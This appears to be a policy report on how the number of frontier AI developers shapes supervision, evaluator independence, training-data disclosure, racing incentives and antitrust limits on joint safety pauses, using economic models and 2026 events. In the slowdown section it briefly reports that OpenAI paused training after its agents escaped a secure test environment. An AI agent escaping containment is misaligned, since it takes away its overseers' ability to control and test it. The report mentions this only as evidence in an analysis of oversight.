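Inspecting a single frontier developer is cheap by the industry's standards. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At $350,000 a year each, roughly what junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn, their time would have cost about $185,000. An inspection fifty times as large would cost less than $10 million per developer, so the supply of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money.

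A smaller group of developers is also easier to bind. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a voluntary testing agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 43 per cent with eight developers and 73 per cent with three. Competition law, however, limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Legislators can already question most of the leading developers together. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a single British hearing for all four, which may include questions about compulsory testing before release.

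The drawback is that a few large companies may have more political influence. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups lobby more easily. Suppose a weaker safety law would save the industry $200 million, and a campaign for it costs $60 million. If five equal developers shared the savings, each would gain $40 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With only three, each would gain about $67 million, enough for any of them to pay for it alone. Developers protected from new competitors also have more profit to defend. In the free-entry example, five developers earn nothing after training costs, while three earn 125 each.

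Frontier developers are already close to the officials who oversee them. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its model evaluation framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*). A month later the chair of a British parliamentary committee objected that Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his post. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest. Both cases show influence in an industry with at least five leading developers, but they don't show that it would grow if there were three.

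A developer with few rivals can also refuse access at less risk to its business. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, but a minister quoted in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) attributed this to strong relationships with developers and mentioned no legal power. If a developer ended that relationship, the government could stop buying from it. The government would lose a sixth of the available supply by dropping one of six equal suppliers, but half by dropping one of two, so a threat to stop buying is less believable when there are fewer developers.

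### Comparing one developer with another

A supervisor who sees only one company has trouble telling whether poor results come from a hard problem or from carelessness. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a solution for local monopolies whose regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator pays each company whatever its service costs, no company gains by economising. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator instead pays each company the average cost of the others, so a company can't raise its own price by spending more. If four companies spend $10, $10, $11 and $15 per unit, the last receives $10.33 and loses $4.67 on every unit until it cuts its costs.

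An AI supervisor could apply the same idea to safety. Suppose every developer runs the same test of how often its monitoring misses a harmful action by an AI agent, and one developer misses more than the rest. The supervisor has to judge whether the gap is larger than ordinary variation, which it can estimate only from the other developers. To be 95 per cent confident, it needs

gap = *t* × *s* × √(*n*/(*n* − 1))

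Here *n* is the number of developers and *s* is the standard deviation of the others' results. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, and it rises steeply when the estimate uses data from very few companies. The table uses an assumed *s* of 2 percentage points.

| Developers | *t* | Gap needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.45 | 5.2 |
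| 6 | 2.78 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 12.71 | 31.1 |
| 2 | none | No gap is enough |

A supervisor that compares developers with one another loses little information when their number falls from six to five, but a fall from four to three makes the comparison almost useless. It therefore matters a great deal whether one counts three frontier developers or eight. A supervisor can recover some of the lost information by testing successive models from the same company, or by including open-weight models a few months behind the frontier.

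Shleifer's method also requires that the companies don't collude, and that they are similar or differ in ways the regulator can adjust for. If two developers know they are being compared with each other, both could do little and still look normal.

### What happened in auditing

Company auditing has been highly concentrated for decades, and outside examiners inspect the firms. Five large firms dominated the world market until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction over the Enron scandal. In 2005 KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. American prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought this was partly because prosecutors feared leaving only three firms able to audit the largest companies. This is the best evidence that a supervisor's threats weaken as the number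 of companies falls, though prosecutors also had KPMG's innocent employees to consider.

A regulator can still make some comparisons among four firms. In its 2023 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found serious deficiencies in 18 per cent of the PwC audits it examined, 21 per cent of Deloitte's, 26 per cent of KPMG's and 37 per cent of EY's. EY's rate was about 15 points above the average of the others, short of the 20 points needed, by the formula above, to conclude from one year's figures that it was unusually high. The board also has results from earlier years and reads the audit files themselves, so it doesn't depend on that comparison alone. An AI supervisor overseeing only a few developers would need similar access to their records.

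### Which developers the safety laws cover

American states and the EU decide which developers to supervise mainly by computing power and revenue.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
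| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Roughly, those training a model with more than 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
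| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | By presumption, those training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Also risk evaluations, incident reports and security |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The larger Comma run, at 8.4 × 10²² operations, is just under the lowest European threshold. Apertus, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, has to meet the EU's general duties but not those for systemic risk. A late-2026 frontier model, at perhaps a hundred times Apertus's total, is above California's compute threshold as well. Anthropic's half-year revenue was more than thirty times the $500 million threshold. MiniMax was below it, since it was losing money in 2025 with costs of about $420 million a year.

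The American states therefore have perhaps five to ten companies to supervise fully. A data rule doesn't change that number if it stops a start-up that would never have earned $500 million. If it removes one of the five leading developers, the state has one fewer framework to read and one fewer source of incident reports, which reduces its work only slightly. The EU has many more companies to supervise. AIAL looked for 59 training-data summaries and found 39, so a single developer makes up less than 2 per cent of the 59.

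Revenue thresholds give supervisors one reason to prefer fewer developers. A newcomer with $400 million in sales could build a frontier model with dangerous abilities and still fall below the threshold for the full duties. Legislators could lower the threshold for developers of the most capable models, but this would add another fixed expense for newcomers.

### What METR could see at Anthropic and what it could publish

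METR's work with Anthropic shows how much an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR took no payment, but it can't do this kind of work unless Anthropic grants it access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether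 its findings depended on it. The redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 were minor by comparison and did not affect the conclusions, according to METR's Lucas Sato.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

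Anthropic justifies its secrecy by pointing to its rivals. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to redact, but a single competitor is enough to make the information sensitive. If a data rule reduced the number of developers from five to four, Anthropic could still make the same argument, and outsiders would have one fewer company to compare it with.

Outside evaluators already benefit from comparing developers. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would have missed this uncertainty if it had only had data from Anthropic.

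METR also tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report and wrote a private report for each company, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. If one of the four had refused to take part, its absence would have been conspicuous because the other three participated.

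METR has criticised Anthropic despite this dependence. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. The dependence affects METR's evidence more than its conclusions. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the text.

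Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside verdicts of this kind cannot replace published evidence. Companies and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so evaluators have to rely on judgement, and others can't build a safety standard from judgements whose basis they can't see. Her objection applies regardless of the number of developers.

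Developers can also choose their evaluators, and other industries suggest that this matters more than how many developers there are. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

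A government could arrange AI evaluations in the same way however many developers there were. Without such an arrangement, fewer developers would make evaluators more dependent on each one, because an evaluator with three possible clients loses a third of its market when it loses one.

### What the transparency index found about training data

Inspectors need to know what a model was trained on to check, for example, whether the data included the answers to a safety test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison of what developers disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern inputs such as data and computing power. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4 per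 cent of the time. The companies could then correct the results, and their corrections raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they once disclosed. Scores for training data were particularly low.

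| Company | How it acquired its data | Size, content and availability of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests its models were scored on, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. A point on the index doesn't always mean that outsiders have the information, because a company also earns one by clearly explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition.

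The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and without them the overall average would have been just under 30. None of the three is at the frontier, but like the low-cost producer in Shleifer's scheme, they show what is possible, in this case that a company can publish this information and stay in business. Legislators can compare them with frontier developers only to a degree, because IBM's model cost about $10 million to build and the company has less to hide from rivals. Even so, a costly data rule could drive out the companies that are the most useful examples of openness without changing the number of frontier developers.

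Open-weight models don't make up for gaps in outside oversight. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### How data rules create records or reasons to hide them

The European Commission's template for public training-data summaries asks providers to list the web domains that supplied the most content and to give the size of their data in broad bands. OpenAI's figure of more than 10 trillion tokens, for example, is the top band for text. For works licensed from rights holders, a provider has to disclose only whether it has such licences and for what kinds of content. It doesn't have to disclose the seller, the price or any exclusivity clause, which someone judging concentration most needs to know. The EU's AI Office can request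 fuller documentation in confidence, so officials may learn more than the public does.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to developers of any size that offer generative AI to people in the state. They must publish a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Writing a summary costs far less than licensing the data, so neither disclosure law is likely to keep a well-funded newcomer from becoming a frontier developer.

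Licences help auditors because they produce contracts, invoices and delivery records. An auditor can compare these with the files in a training set and ask about any files they don't account for. Under a statutory licence, one public body could hold comparable records for every developer. Free use creates no such records, though a developer may keep logs from its crawler. Confidential deals do create them, but only the parties to the contract can see them.

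Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages disclosure, although the wide range of scores suggests that companies also have a choice. At $3,000 per book, the rate in Anthropic's settlement, a developer that published a list of 10,000 books it had copied illegally might have to pay $30 million. But litigation also forces companies to reveal information they would never volunteer. The public knows about the 80 billion tokens that publishers withheld from Google only because a government lawyer questioned a Google executive in court.

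How developers pay for training data also affects how honestly they report what they used. If they pay a fee for each work, they can save money by leaving works off the list, and an inspector would have to search trillions of tokens to catch the omission. If they instead pay a share of revenue, listing another book doesn't raise the fee.

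## Assessing what fewer developers would mean for safety spending and racing

Outside inspectors see only part of what a developer does, so safety depends heavily on how careful developers choose to be. Testing a model takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead of its rivals.

### How a race can reduce precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. It has four steps:

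1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, *µ*, is higher. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which can outweigh any difference in skill when *µ* is 1 but only a small difference when *µ* is 5.

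Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier.

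If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
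|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in every case except one. The exception is when skill matters most and teams know only their own capability. Adding teams then lowers the risk at first, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. The risk is lowest with four teams, at just under 1.3 per cent, and reaches 4.8 per cent with eight.

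Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and can test each other's released models, so the bottom row probably fits them best. Some of the openness that helps inspectors could therefore make a race worse. The percentages mean little because the theoretical model has a single prize and no customers, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and can recover from falling behind.

### Close rivals and distant followers

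When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend only on the second-placed team. Suppose five teams have capabilities of 5, 4.8, 3, 2 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the three weakest teams drop out, the chance is still 60 per cent. If the second team drops out instead, the leader is 2 ahead and can choose complete safety.

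The table shows more risk with five teams because the model draws each team's capability at random, and the top two tend to be closer together when there are more teams. The average gap between them is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. But a data rule is more likely to remove some developers than others. A licensing duty mostly stops newcomers and followers that are short of money, and leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as close to each other as before.

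Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes White House economic official Ryan Baasch calling it a blessing that the US has "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models overtake each other every week. Such close competition is good for prices and capability, but in the race model it is the most dangerous situation, because the leader is barely ahead and could lose its lead by slowing down to take precautions.

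Rules that affect the gap between the leading developers could matter more. The model predicts that a leader would take more care if exclusive data put it clearly ahead. A duty to share that data with the second-placed developer would have the opposite effect, even though it would make the market more competitive. Europe's order on Google's search data is too limited to change the gap much, since recipients can't train general-purpose models on the data.

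Distant followers could also release dangerous models, a risk the race model leaves out because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 15 per cent with eight developers, 10 per cent with five and 6 per cent with three.

Followers also limit how long the leaders can pause. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so leaders that paused for six months might find that others had caught up. Followers might catch up more slowly if they depend on distilling the leaders' models. A data rule that held followers back would give the leaders more time, though they might not use it for safety.

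### What a higher data price does

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added the cost of inputs to a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. With *X*ₚ spent on performance and *X*ₛ on safety,

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponents α and β set how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The exponent θ sets how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

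A higher input price makes developers buy less for both safety and capability. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that this improves safety only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. Suppose also that each developer starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and that a price rise makes it halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 91.5 per cent, because a less capable model is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 88 per cent, because the cut in safety work matters more than the drop in capability.

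Data fits this model imperfectly, because a developer can use the same chips for performance or safety, while news archives and code mainly improve performance. A rule that raised the price of news archives would make performance more expensive relative to safety, which should favour caution more than a rise in chip prices would. Higher pay for the experts who write test questions on dangerous topics would have the opposite effect, because it would make safety more expensive relative to performance.

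A lump-sum licence doesn't change the price of the next unit of data, so it wouldn't alter how developers in this model divide their spending. It could affect safety only by driving some developers out of the market, as in the free-entry example, but Jensen and colleagues don't allow developers to enter or leave.

Their results on unequal prices are closer to the case of exclusive data. Giving one developer a modest cost advantage often reduces safety, but a very large advantage increases it, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can turn to precautions. This assumes a fixed prize for winning, so a developer that also wanted better models for their own sake might keep pushing performance.

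A duty to share data would help weaker developers, and the effect of that help also depends on θ. When greater capability makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the weaker developer encourages both sides to cut corners. When capability and safety conflict little, the weaker developer can compete without cutting corners, and helping it is usually better than helping the stronger one. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically under many sets of assumptions but did not prove them.

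### When rivalry rewards safety

Competition can also make developers more careful. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are both capable and safe. In such a market, θ is low or even negative, and a developer that neglects safety falls behind.

Anthropic has long argued that its example would lead rivals to improve their safety practices in a "race to the top". Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, thinks this claim now conflicts with what the company has become. There is some evidence for Anthropic's claim. Anthropic published a policy linking its safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and a published framework doesn't show how much a company spends on following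 it.

The commercial reward for safety depends on how many customers would leave after an accident. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. If a serious accident would drive away a tenth of that business, cutting the yearly chance of one by 5 percentage points is worth about $340 million a year in expected revenue. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice, but they need another developer to switch to. One good alternative may be enough, in which case a fall from five developers to three would weaken the threat of losing customers much less than a fall from two to one.

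Staff also need alternative employers. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Dubach. If a data rule had stopped them, safety researchers would have had fewer potential employers, and OpenAI would now lack one of its closest rivals. Anthropic's entry therefore rewarded caution but also intensified the race.

None of this works if outsiders can't see how careful a developer is. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and press reports said it had never received that share. Customers had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise while it was in force.

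Insurers can demand evidence that ordinary customers can't, and they would charge careless developers more if the law made developers liable for harm to outsiders. But insurers would have few past claims to base their prices on, and no policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

### Evidence from banks, emissions tests and hospitals

No study has measured how the number of frontier developers affects their spending on safety. In other industries, the effect of competition depends on what customers want and what companies have to lose.

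Car owners want their cars to pass emissions tests, even when the cars pollute. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted prices, so stations had a strong reason to compete by being lenient.

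In England, by contrast, a 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital while the government fixed the price of treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential competitors with those that had few, before and after the reform. Patients became less likely to die in the more competitive areas, and treatment cost no more.

AI customers resemble both groups. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to be reliable, so competition should encourage developers to make it reliable. But the same company gains nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital, and it may be annoyed when the safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Competition could therefore weaken this kind of safeguard, as it weakened testing at the emissions stations.

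In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022), Carlson, Correia and Luck studied how entry costs affected American banks in the nineteenth century. A new national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. Existing banks didn't have to raise more when a census showed that their town had passed 6,000, so the higher requirement fell only on newcomers, much like a data licence that exempts earlier training. Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risks and were more likely to fail.

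The usual explanation is that a protected bank has valuable future profits to lose. The same reasoning may apply to AI developers. Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by skipping a month of tests, but doing so adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that destroys it. For a company worth $380 billion, Anthropic's valuation in February 2026, the expected loss is $3.8 billion, so the tests are worth doing. For a company worth $10 billion, the expected loss is only $100 million. Small followers may therefore be more reckless than leaders, which is an argument for a rule that reduces their number.

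But the evidence from banking is mixed. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006) examined about 2,500 American banks and a second set from 134 non-industrialised countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. One explanation is that banks with market power charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects. The historical study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because towns just above and below 6,000 people were otherwise similar, though nineteenth-century banks are very different from AI companies.

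### Why fewer developers can agree more easily

Developers could escape a race by agreeing on precautions. Suppose *n* equal developers share a profit of 1 each period while they all hold back. One that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a developer values next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's, it keeps its word when

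δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold for δ is 0.67 with three developers, 0.80 with five and 0.88 with eight, so smaller groups can sustain an agreement more easily. If rivals can detect cheating sooner, each period is shorter and δ is closer to 1. In a real race, though, a developer that cheated might gain a lead it never lost, and the threat of future punishment would then not deter it.

Economists use the same calculation for price-fixing cartels. An industry with few enough firms to keep a safety agreement can also keep an agreement on prices, and a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money, whatever its motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

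The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

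| Arrangement | What developers do after a model fails a safety test | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | All of them stop, under a contract with each other | High, as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | All of them stop, under separate contracts with one auditor | Considerable, though a court might weigh the benefits |
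| Legal requirement | All of them stop because the law says so | None |

Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably be legal. An agreement to pause, which matters most in a race, is the most likely to break the law.

### The dispute over a joint slowdown in 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

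Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all such subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which they say reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff from several developers described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

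The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Executives can publicly favour a slowdown, and ask the government to impose one, without promising each other anything. But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written, and a court might read same-day replies to a specific proposal as acceptance.

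The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and at least one has done so despite having close rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carries a report from later that month that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. This suggests that the race model underestimates how readily companies slow down after failures that the public can see.

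The waiver has met strong opposition in Washington, although senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

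In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) similarly calls it a ruse.

The objection is strongest where newcomers can't enter. If leaders in an open market agreed to slow down, a newcomer could overtake them, which would limit their profits and the value of the slowdown. If a data rule had already closed the market, the leaders could slow down for as long as they liked and keep their customers. A government that allowed safety agreements would therefore have more reason to keep data accessible. It would also need a way to stop a newcomer from using the slowdown to release an untested model, such as a legal requirement that covers every developer.

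### Legal routes to cooperation

Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The Act could cover shared safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

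Congress could instead copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. An exemption for exchanging information would help developers warn each other, but it wouldn't clearly allow them to agree to stop training.

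The agencies can also say in advance which plans they will tolerate. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed this kind of guidance. Such guidance has a serious gap, however, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who sued in September.

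In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the general guidelines for cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) responds to a consultation on new guidelines that ran from February to April 2026. The old guidelines presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could replace it. With eight frontier developers, up to five could have worked together under that presumption. With five developers, only two could have done so, and with four, no joint project would have qualified.

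With fewer developers, an agreement is therefore easier to reach and keep but harder to make legal. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and warnings, but a binding pause still seems to need legislation.

### Strict data rules in one country

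Copyright law applies country by country. If a country's rule covers only training within its borders, developers can train abroad and sell the finished model at home. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training from its English lawsuit against Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

Developers that can't move abroad are at a disadvantage when only their own country charges a royalty. Suppose the two home developers in the four-developer free-entry example owe a royalty of 10 per unit, while the two abroad owe nothing. Earnings before training costs fall from 144 to 36 for each home developer, too little to pay for another model, and rise to 256 for each foreign one. The total number of developers may recover as others enter abroad, but the country that passed the rule loses its developers.

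A rule that applies to every model sold in a market, as Europe's opt-out policy is meant to, treats domestic and foreign developers alike. It works only if the market is large enough that developers would rather comply than leave. It is also hard to enforce against open-weight models, which people can download from sites in other countries.

The effect on the race depends on which country acts. A strict licensing duty in the EU would hardly affect the gap between the leaders, because none of them is European. The same duty in the United States would slow the American leaders. If clearing rights delayed each of their training runs by a month, they would lose about a third of their 93-day lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. American officials might then press them to save time on testing.

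A race between countries may also be more hostile than one between companies. In the race model with two teams, public capabilities and *µ* set to 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Going from two teams to five has the same effect. A data rule that replaced a domestic rival with an equally capable foreign one could therefore increase the danger without changing the number of developers. Governments may be able to make binding agreements that companies can't, but they would find it harder to check each other's training runs.

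### Data rules and chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and those controls affect the race differently from a licensing duty.

| | Licensing duty at home | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mainly developers in the country that acts | Mainly foreign developers, and chip makers that lose sales |
| Effect on the country's lead | Shrinks it | Extends it |
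| Effect on entry at home | Makes it harder | Little, or slightly easier if more chips stay at home |
| Main ways around it | Training abroad, synthetic data | Renting chips abroad, smuggling, distillation |

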